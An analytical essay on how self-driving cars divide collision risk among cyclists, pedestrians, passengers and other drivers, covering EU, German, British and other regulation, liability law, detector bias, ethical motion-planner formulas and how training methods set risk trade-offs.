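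EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes some of these ideas binding. It forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and it forbids putting the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. Operators need more than vehicle approval, and in February 2026 Bitkom was still asking for a single EU-wide approval of operations and operating areas.

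The international standard ISO 39003, published as ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), is much weaker. It has clauses on protecting other road users and on unavoidable collisions, but ISO (2023) states that it sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions. It lists matters that designers should consider, and ISO says they can choose to certify themselves against it. It covers only "level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves on any road in any conditions, so it excludes a taxi that can drive itself only within certain cities. A company could follow ISO 39003 and still give priority to its passengers, as long as it had considered the question.

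### Britain, the UN, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Britain overall. Neither aim mentions particular groups of road users, so a fleet that cut total deaths by a third but killed more cyclists could still satisfy the aim of safer roads.

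According to Koopman and Widen, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 2022 that Britain avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups. Ministers could still add this to the principles, and they should. Koopman and Widen illustrate the problem with an imagined fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses.

In 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act by the second half of 2027. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports that London's first driverless taxis still carried safety drivers in September 2026, and that the city's transport authority had not yet published its guidance for permits. The Act requires authorities granting these permits to consider what can be learned from a service about meeting the needs of older and disabled passengers, but this duty does not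 cover older and disabled people crossing the road.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It is meant for roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it contains little guidance on protecting them. A broader regulation on automated driving systems was due for a UN vote in June 2026.

The German and EU rules do not bind companies operating in the United States or China, which have their own rules. In the US, the federal government sets vehicle standards, while the states write traffic rules and most liability law. A 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking includes a test in which a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. A car passes by stopping, so the test protects children without ranking anyone's life. In China, a provision of Shenzhen's 2022 regulation covers compensation after a crash, not whom the car should protect. When a driverless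 car is at fault, its owner or manager must pay first, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

### Slowing down for a child

Under Germany's traffic code, drivers must rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help by slowing down and being ready to brake, according to the copy published by DRK Saarland, a regional branch of the German Red Cross. The clause of the 2021 law that forbids weighting by personal characteristics also requires driverless cars to obey the traffic rules for driving, so a car that ignored age and disability altogether would break the law.

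As worded, the ban applies only when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Before that point, the car may treat a child differently from an adult, and the traffic code requires it to. If someone's age is uncertain, the car can treat them as a child, which usually delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

The distinction is harder to build into software than to write into a law, because the same setting can produce both lawful caution and a choice between victims by age. Suppose a planner counts harm to a child as twice as bad as the same harm to an adult. On an ordinary street, this makes the car slow down near children, as the traffic code requires. In an emergency, the planner might have to choose between a path with a 50% chance of killing a child and one with a 60% chance of killing an adult. With equal weights, it would steer towards the child, because 0.5 is less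 than 0.6. Doubling the weight for the child raises 0.5 to 1.0, so the planner steers towards the adult instead.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights equal and adding a separate rule that slows the car near children. Slowing down is the simplest way to take extra care. Giving a child more room is legally less straightforward because it shifts some risk to oncoming drivers.

If every such shift counted as endangering a life, the ban would cover ordinary lane-keeping and conflict with the traffic code. The ban is better read as covering only emergencies in which somebody's life is in immediate danger. In its explanation, the government discusses the clause as a rule for dilemmas, which supports this reading.

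Injury estimates raise a similar problem. A planner that estimated harm accurately by age would tend to steer towards the younger person in an emergency, who would probably be hurt less, as in Goodall's example. That looks like weighting by physical constitution, even if the developer only wanted an accurate forecast. Estimating that a pedestrian will suffer more than someone inside a car seems acceptable, because being on foot is a situation, not a personal characteristic. But a wheelchair is both a way of travelling and a sign of disability, and the German rules do not specify which matters more.

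### Discrimination law and a known detection gap

The ban on weighting people probably does not cover a detector that misses children more often than adults, because the developer never assigned anyone a weight. The German regulation's other duties fit this case better. Cars must detect other road users as well as the state of the art allows, and they must take special care around children, which they cannot do if they fail to detect them.

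Discrimination law fits this problem poorly. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which is a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group without adequate justification. A system that fails to detect wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians resembles this. However, the Act's rules for businesses protect people who want or use a service, and a pedestrian hit by a taxi is usually not its customer. Those rules also exclude age discrimination against anyone under 18, so they would not help with the best-documented gap in detection, which affects children.

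The European experts' recommendation against discrimination has a similar limit, because Bonnefon and colleagues direct it mainly at users of the vehicles. British public authorities have a wider duty to consider equality in their decisions. This duty should apply when they write safety principles or grant permits, but it only requires them to consider the gap, not to close it.

### Product liability

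Product-liability law applies whether or not the injured person is a customer. The German commission wanted manufacturers to keep monitoring systems after selling them and to improve them where possible and reasonable. BMVI compares driving software to an airbag that kills someone by inflating wrongly. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk.

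A company would struggle to use that defence if it knew its detector missed children and could have fixed the problem at a reasonable cost. Published research and complaints can both put a company on notice. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, told Giles that driverless cars often mistake wheelchairs for bikes. A developer who hears this has a reason to measure how often it happens, though Wilk's remark is not itself a measurement.

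The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This could help an injured pedestrian who has no other way to learn how the vehicle's pedestrian detector performs.

Proving that the gap caused a particular injury would still be difficult. In Li and colleagues' tests, detectors missed an average of about 44% of children and 24% of adults. If a better detector missed only 24% of children, and still found every child the current detectors find, it would find 20 of every 44 children now missed, or 45%. A family that had to show that equal detection would probably have saved their child, meaning a chance of more than 50%, would fall just short if they relied on those averages alone.

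A claim based on a better available detector could be stronger. In the same tests, Cascade R-CNN would have found about 57% of the children PRNet missed. But the tests measured detection in single images, so a court would need records from the crash itself.

German law gives injured people a right to request some of those records to support a claim. The statute, published on Gesetze im Internet, requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed and acceleration. The list does not expressly include what the detector registered or how it labelled it, though both were crucial evidence in the Tempe investigation.

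In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash in which a car using its driver-assistance system killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The case concerned the system's design and how Tesla had presented it. No widely reported case has been decided on whether a detector performed worse for one group of people than for others.

Rules that make it easier for victims to get compensation may also keep courts from considering how a vehicle distributes risk. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate injured people without proof of fault, and in Britain, the insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident. An injured child can therefore receive compensation without anyone examining how well the car detects children.

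## Motion planners that divide risk by an explicit rule

A developer can write the division of risk into the motion planner's cost function instead of leaving it to settings chosen for other reasons. Several research groups have published planners that do this. In simulation, a planner whose cost function includes everyone's risk greatly reduces harm to pedestrians and cyclists and adds little harm to its own car's occupants. Most of that benefit comes from including other people's risk at all, and much less from the exact mix of moral principles.

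### How a planner scores a path

Several times a second, a typical planner generates many paths that the car could follow over the next few seconds, with different speeds and positions across the road. It discards those the car cannot physically drive and scores the rest with a cost function such as

J(u) = w_risk · J_risk(u) + w_mobility · J_mobility(u) + w_comfort · J_comfort(u)

Here u is a path, J_risk measures its danger, J_mobility measures the time it loses, and J_comfort measures how harshly the car brakes and steers. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and a moment later the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

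The weights w work as exchange rates. If risk has a weight of 100 per unit and delay has a weight of 1 per second, the planner will accept a second of delay to avoid a hundredth of a unit of risk. J_risk also needs its own rule for combining several people's risks into one number.

The most fully documented rule of this kind comes from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich, who published their planner's code with *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, develops it further. The planner plans two seconds ahead and updates its plan ten times a second.

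### Estimating probability and harm

For each person or vehicle nearby, a neural network predicts a most likely position at each future moment, surrounded by a bell-shaped cloud of less likely ones. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the part of the cloud that the car's body would cover:

p = ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy

where f is the density of the cloud and the integral runs over the car's outline.

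The harm estimate starts from how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. For party A, hit by party B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5.

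A second formula converts the change in speed into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients c from a US government database of crashes, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, crashes into the driver's side looked worse than crashes into the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied. The researchers set the two sides equal so that the planner would not score a crash into the passenger's side as the better one. They deliberately left out age and sex.

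Each person's risk on a path is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it:

R_i(u) = max over t of p_i(t) · H_i(t)

The planner takes the maximum because consecutive moments mostly involve the same possible collision, and a sum would count it repeatedly. According to Geisslinger, producing these estimates takes most of the extra computing time, and calculating the moral cost from them takes only about 0.1% of it.

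### Five principles in one formula

The planner first applies the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If at least one path keeps the risk at or below this limit, the planner chooses only among such paths. If none does, it ignores comfort and lost time and considers only risk. In one of Geisslinger's examples, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With R_max set at one in ten million, the same car stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking.

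The other four principles are terms in the cost function. With n risks to consider, they are

- total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n
- equality: J_E = the sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs
- the worst-off: J_M = (the largest H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = r₁·R₁ + … + r_n·R_n, where each r_i is at least 0 and less than 1

and the planner combines them as

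J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

The last term effectively multiplies a person's risk by 1 − r_i in the total, so the planner gives less weight to people who helped create the danger. The planner works out where each road user could legally go and assigns them some responsibility for any collision that could only happen outside that area. Drivers of motor vehicles also always bear a little responsibility, depending on the vehicle's mass. Geisslinger left the values of r_i open. Applied literally, the term would discount the risk to a child who runs into the road, even though German traffic law demands extra care in that case.

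Because r_i stays below 1, the total never falls when somebody's risk rises. The designers meant this to stop the planner from punishing anyone, but the equality term can undo it. Suppose one person faces 4 units of risk and another faces 1. Raising the second person's risk to 2 increases the average from 2.5 to 3 but cuts the difference from 3 to 2. If the average and the difference have equal weights, the planner ranks this change as better, although it helps nobody. Raising the risk of the safest person in a scene has this effect whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, unless the worst-off term prevents it.

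### Choosing the weights

The equal weights that the original paper used as an example allow this kind of levelling down. Geisslinger then derived weights from an online survey in which participants made nine choices between two options. Each option specified a probability of collision and a level of harm for two people. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. These weights avoid levelling down unless the safest person bears more than about 55% of the responsibility.

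The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of the 247 participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is fairly good evidence that people's choices reflect these principles, but participants weighted them differently. The weight for the worst-off varied by about 85 percentage points between participants, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. Most participants were German, and 80% were men.

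Critics can fairly call such weights arbitrary, but a planner that leaves out other people's risk also follows an arbitrary rule, because it gives that risk a weight of zero. Publishing the weights at least lets outsiders check how much the planner's choices depend on them, and the lane-position example in the opening section shows how.

| Position of the car (invented example) | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest risk | Sum of differences |
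|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| B: in between | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C: close to the oncoming traffic | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

Minimising total risk selects A. Maximin and minimising the differences in risk both select B, and a rule that puts the cyclist first selects C. If the planner combines the first three rules using the survey's weights, with the highest expected harm as the measure for the worst-off, B wins with the lowest score, 2.54, compared with 3.31 for A and 3.84 for C. B also wins with equal weights. A would win only if total risk had more than six-sevenths of the weight, so in this case people could disagree considerably about the weights and still choose the same position.

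The Munich planner's own worst-off term uses the harm a collision would cause and ignores how likely the collision is. At a given speed, moving sideways changes the probability of hitting the cyclist much more than it changes the injury, so the term would barely distinguish A, B and C and would mainly reward driving more slowly. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* for taking some principles out of context and for using principles that can directly oppose each other. The first criticism seems right about the worst-off term. The second is less damaging, since the purpose of a weighted sum is to settle such conflicts. Used alone, the equality term would score certain, maximal harm to two people as better than a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them.

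### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested six versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. The "ethical" version used the survey's weights, the "selfish" one counted only the car's own risk, and the baseline ignored risk. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions, where one unit corresponds roughly to one serious injury. The column for other vehicles is the harm to all other road users minus the harm to vulnerable ones.

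| Planner | The car itself | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and raised harm to the car by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car. But harm to the car rose by only 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. Those people gained nothing from the car's journey, so the result is harder to defend than if only the car had taken on more harm.

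Minimising only total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the full mix, and slightly better for everyone else. The 0.08 difference for vulnerable road users is smaller than the harm a single collision can cause. The equality term protected them best but left the car much worse off. The worst-off term did badly for everyone and left vulnerable road users with more harm than the selfish planner did, probably because it doesn't account for how likely a collision is.

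The limit on acceptable risk, R_max, affected total harm more than the choice between the ethical and selfish versions did. Setting R_max to one in 100,000 reduced total harm under the ethical planner from 15.21 to 12.00 and hardly changed how that harm was divided between the groups. Making the limit ten times stricter brought total harm back up to 12.73.

### Whose view of the risk

A planner can count everyone's risk and still estimate all of it from the car's own viewpoint. Tolksdorf and colleagues object to this because road users can differ in how much they know about each other, as in their blind-spot example. Their planner therefore estimates each possible collision twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's presumed uncertainty about the car. It can then minimise either of two costs, or their average:

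J_own = (w / N) · Σ γ(t) · R(car)

J_others = (w / N) · Σ γ(t) · R(other)

J_collective = (J_own + J_others) / 2

The sums run over the N other road users and all moments in the plan, and γ(t) can give later moments less weight. Minimising J_collective in effect minimises total risk, calculated from both sides.

Switching from J_own to J_collective slightly increased the car's risk and reduced the risk to other road users, as described in the opening section. The purely altruistic planner, which used J_others, had the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective planner did. Considering others slowed the car only slightly, at least at T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios. There the collective planner covered about 1% less distance than the selfish one.

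The car also behaved differently depending on what other people knew about it. In a merging scene, it took a narrow gap when the drivers around it could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed and used a larger gap further back. The same method could give a blind pedestrian more room without valuing some lives above others, but only if the car could estimate what the pedestrian knows about it. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand, because there are hardly any models yet of how others perceive it.

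They also write that the Munich planner does not account for these differences between road users. That is true of differences in knowledge but not of differences in injury, since the planner's harm formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different values. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) reuse that formula and the first three moral terms as a penalty that a car learns to keep low during training. They treat all road users equally, but note that a developer could multiply the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by an extra factor.

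### Strict priorities and rulebooks

Some designers rank their aims instead of setting exchange rates between them. Goodall describes a system by Gerdes and Thornton that gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. In the lane example, such a car picks C. It would still pick C if that cut the cyclist's expected harm only from 3 to 2.9 and raised the passenger's to 50, because no gain on a lower-ranked aim can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one.

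A rulebook is a more flexible form of ranking. Each rule scores how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance, and the designer ranks the rules. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranking rule less badly. Two rules can also have equal rank, or no ranking relative to each other.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. If the rules covering the risks to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver have equal rank, the rulebook places none of A, B and C above the others. The designer still has to choose the weights that combine the three risks into one score.

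A planner that ranks its rules strictly still has to use numbers when outcomes are uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards people on the pavement. The highest rule is to avoid hitting them, and the measure of harm is the square of the collision speed. Staying in lane comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Some of the pedestrians take a slowing car as a sign that they can cross.

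| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if they do | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and position | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brakes hard and stops | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Compared with keeping the same speed, slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so expected harm rises nearly eightfold. A designer who looks only at the worst case would still prefer slowing gently. A designer who tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision would let the car keep its speed, because that path then breaks no rule. If the designer tolerates no chance of a collision, the car brakes or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane.

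A car can therefore rank pedestrians above everything else and still endanger them to avoid holding up traffic. The tolerance determines how much danger they bear, just as a weight would. It can also make a strict ranking less extreme. In the lane example, if a cyclist-first rule accepted up to 3 units of expected harm to the cyclist, only A would break it. A second rule to minimise total expected harm would then favour B over C.

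The need to compute in real time weakens strict rankings further. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Solving the tiers strictly in order would take too long, so the planner squares each violation, multiplies it by a weight that differs greatly between tiers, and adds up the results. Suppose the weight is 10,000 for safety and 1 for comfort. A safety violation of 0.01 then adds 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 to the total, the same as a comfort violation of 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation.

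The prototype also has a rule that allocates risk, though its designers don't describe it that way. To save time, all the rules in a tier share a single penalty at each moment, set by the worst violation. If the car is too close to one person, being almost as close to a second adds nothing to the score. This is maximin applied to distance, and it ignores how many people are in danger. The collision rule covers only three tracked road users at a time and requires the same clearance from each, whether truck or cyclist.

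In 150 recorded traffic scenes, the prototype followed the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the human drivers. It did worse on some rules, including speed limits, by 2.3 percentage points. It usually found a path in 28 milliseconds. It also logs how far it broke each rule in every planning cycle, so an engineer can look up which trade-offs it made and when.

### Crude estimates and fixed traffic

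All these planners depend on estimates that are much rougher than their formulas suggest. The Munich harm model doesn't include the number of people in a vehicle, so it counts a full bus as one road user. People in the German lane survey, by contrast, moved the car away from the fuller vehicle. The model also uses one injury curve for all pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't account for older people's more fragile bones. Adding age would make the forecast more accurate, but German law probably forbids a car from using age to decide where to steer in an emergency. The model is therefore crude partly by choice. It could still count a bus as more than one person without using anyone's personal characteristics.

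A more basic weakness of the simulations is that the other traffic in both Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's tests follows a fixed script. If the car slows, a vehicle behind will hit it, whereas most real drivers would brake. This may be why the strictest risk limit increased harm, and it probably makes caution look more harmful than it is. Geisslinger also could not test the responsibility principle, because only the car could avoid a collision.

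Real people also adapt over months. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them may step into the road. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that the responsibility term could discourage this, but pedestrians would have to know about the term and believe in it. Wongpiromsarn's example includes people's immediate reactions, though with invented probabilities.

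### People the planner never sees

If the detector overlooks the cyclist in the lane example, the planner has only the passenger and the oncoming driver to consider.

| Position of the car | Total | Highest risk | Difference | Actual risk to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Every rule now picks A, the position closest to the cyclist, so the choice of moral principle no longer matters. This includes the cyclist-first rule, which has no cyclist to put first, provided its next aim is to protect the other two.

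Geisslinger leaves detection errors to the developers of the detector, and Li and Okhrin assume that detection is reliable. A planner could do better by treating each weak detection as a person who may be there, with a low probability, instead of discarding every detection below a confidence threshold. The car would sometimes slow down needlessly, and this approach would not help a child the detector misses entirely, whose safety depends more on the car's speed than on its cost function.

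## How training sets the balance of risk in learned drivers

Engineers can look up and change the weights in a hand-written planner, but a driving system trained end to end has no such weights. It is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-Drive* that it has no intermediate step where anyone could compare a decision with the reasons for it. The network still divides risk, because it has to pass a cyclist at some distance. That distance depends on the training data, the loss (the formula that scores the network's errors during training) and, in some systems, a reward for good driving.

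### Weighting a detector's mistakes

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples, so a larger group has more influence. The training images that Wilson's team labelled contained 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 789 darker-skinned people. If every example counts equally, the lighter-skinned group has about 3.5 times as much influence as the darker-skinned group.

To find out whether this caused the gap in their results, Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector with a weight α on the darker-skinned group:

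L = L_lighter + α · L_darker + L_other

The table gives the average precision when a correct box needed 75% overlap, averaged over ten training runs.

| Weight α | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Accuracy improved for both groups, so the extra weight did not reduce it for lighter-skinned people. But the gap shrank by only about a point, and the scores for darker-skinned people typically varied by two or three points between runs. These results are better evidence that reweighting is harmless than that it makes detection more equal.

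Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues applied the same idea to types of road user in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes* (2024). They weighted each type by the inverse of its share of the labels in nuScenes, a large driving dataset, so a mistake about a cyclist counted almost nine times as much as one about a pedestrian. They also repeated rare examples and added rotated and flipped images. The average overlap between predicted and true positions rose from 71.3% to 75.6% for one model and from 74.9% to 79.2% for another. They published only averages for the results after these changes, so it is unclear whether cyclists gained more than pedestrians.

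Neither of these studies weighted the loss by age, although the detection gap is largest for children. In nuScenes, children make up 0.28% of the labels and adults 21.61%. Under Katare's formula, a mistake about a child would count about 77 times as much as one about an adult, so a few mislabelled children could distort the training.

Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help the people whom detectors miss most. In *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021) had a detector label 3.46 million images and then trained on those labels. Miss rates fell by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. One possible reason is that a detector can't label the people it overlooks, so they are also missing from the new training data.

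Synthetic images could supply the missing examples, but the evidence comes from research outside driving. *WheelPose* (2024) used simulated wheelchair users to improve software that locates people's joints. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) reduced gender and skin-tone bias by training only on synthetic images, but found that mixing them with real ones introduced misleading correlations. For example, if most of the wheelchair users in a training set were computer-generated, a detector might learn to recognise signs of computer rendering instead of wheelchairs.

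### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a network to do what human drivers did in recorded traffic. A simple loss is the squared distance between the network's path and the driver's, added up over time:

L = Σ ‖x_network(t) − x_driver(t)‖²

Suppose four drivers in five leave a cyclist one metre of room and the fifth leaves two. If nothing in the scene explains the difference, the network minimises its loss by leaving 1.2 metres, whether or not that is safe. The loss is also the same for an error of 30 centimetres towards the cyclist as for one of 30 centimetres away.

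Imitation can even exaggerate a human bias. Suppose drivers stop for 55% of one group of pedestrians and 45% of another. A network that always takes the more common action would stop for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It would not need labels for the groups, because the camera images contain the same cues that the drivers saw. Drivers in Austin yield to some groups more often than others, so developers who train on ordinary traffic should check whether their networks exaggerate such gaps.

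Some developers copy the habits of one person instead of the average driver. *Drive My Way* (2026) tunes a model to an individual's driving style, and the versions tuned to two of the four drivers accelerated harder and followed other vehicles more closely. The passenger may enjoy this, but a shorter gap also increases the risk to the people in front, who did not agree to it.

### The price of a minute

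In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Designers commonly reward progress and penalise collisions. The relative sizes of the reward and the penalty determine how much risk of injury the system is trained to accept to save a given amount of time.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 1,000 points for a collision. A manoeuvre that saves m minutes and raises the probability of a collision by q is worthwhile whenever

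m − 1,000·q > 0

The car will therefore accept one extra collision for every 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) it saves its passengers. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury, that is one serious injury for about every week saved.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to find the risk that a reward accepts. They compared three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway and one in which the car stays parked. They then calculated the probability of success p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

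G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Of the nine published rewards for which they could do this, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where such a standard doesn't apply.)

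These were research projects, and a small collision penalty can be useful early in training, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. But all eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. That can happen without anyone working out how much danger the reward allows.

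The terms included in or omitted from a reward can also affect risk. A reward that omits passenger comfort does not penalise violent braking. One reward that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

They propose valuing every outcome in dollars, and cite the $11.6 million that the US transport department used in 2020 as the value of preventing a death. If a passenger's minute is worth 30 cents and earns 1 point, the penalty for a death should be about 39 million points. This would at least make the trade-offs between outcomes explicit, though it leaves open who should bear the risk.

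The same method works on newer rewards. Li and Okhrin give 25 points for arriving and subtract 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Hitting a pedestrian is therefore penalized no more than leaving the road. Counting only these points, setting off is better than staying parked if 25(1 − p) − 15p is above zero, where p is now the chance of hitting a pedestrian. This is true for any p below 62.5%. However, Li and Okhrin also add a separate limit on risk.

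### Training under a risk limit

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the reward from the harm. The system maximises its expected reward J while keeping its expected risk cost D below a limit η. A common method is to maximise

J − λ · (D − η)

and to raise λ during training whenever the risk exceeds the limit. The designer chooses the limit, and training finds the exchange rate λ needed to meet it.

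Li and Okhrin trained their system on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes in a simulator and tested it on 75 others. The results below use the strictest of their three limits where a limit applies.

| Training method | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk as a penalty in the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
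| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one scene, a cyclist was riding on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. One system, trained only on the reward, squeezed past the cyclist, while the system with a limit on everyone's risk stayed behind.

Li and Okhrin also replayed dangerous moments more often during training, because these were so rare that ordinary training gave them little influence. Without the extra replay, the risk to others under the same limit was 0.165, more than twice as high as with it. However, the risk estimates used in training were probably unrealistically accurate for pedestrians and cyclists, because they were based on those people's actual future paths with some random error added.

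A single limit on risk controls the total but not who bears it. If the limit is 10 units, a policy can meet it by putting 8 units on drivers and 2 on cyclists, or the reverse. Training will select whichever policy earns more reward. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses a single bound on risk.

Separate limits on the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and occupants would prevent this, and the mathematics for them already exists. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a general method that sets a limit for each kind of unwanted outcome, learns a separate estimate for each and allows only actions that stay within every limit. Its example is a machine that must avoid collisions without running down its battery. Nobody appears to have published a test of such limits for different types of road user. A test would be worthwhile because the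 limits would express the European experts' principle that no group should end up worse off.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Developers can also ask people which of two manoeuvres is better and train on the answers. A common model of these choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is a learned score. A second stage trains the car to choose manoeuvres with high scores.

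Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this on 200 abstract crash scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers, in which a car could stay on course or swerve left or right. Two people with no training in ethics supplied the comparisons. The trained model chose the option with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test scenarios, but this rate peaked at 90.3% when the researchers removed the human feedback. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to actively redirecting harm, and that the model learned this preference accurately.

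The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The model never swerved left, although swerving left would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the scenarios. It did swerve right, and no plausible moral preference would explain that difference. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the learned score overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. The experiment shows that preference training can go badly wrong with little data, but it is weak evidence about what people want cars to do.

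Some developers replace human raters with a model. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model to compare possible paths and trained a driving model directly on the comparisons rather than on a separate score. Combined with imitation learning, the driving model scored 8.16 on a measure of human preference, against 8.01 with human comparisons. The human data had only three pairs per scene, while the vision-language model supplied up to 11, so quantity may explain the difference.

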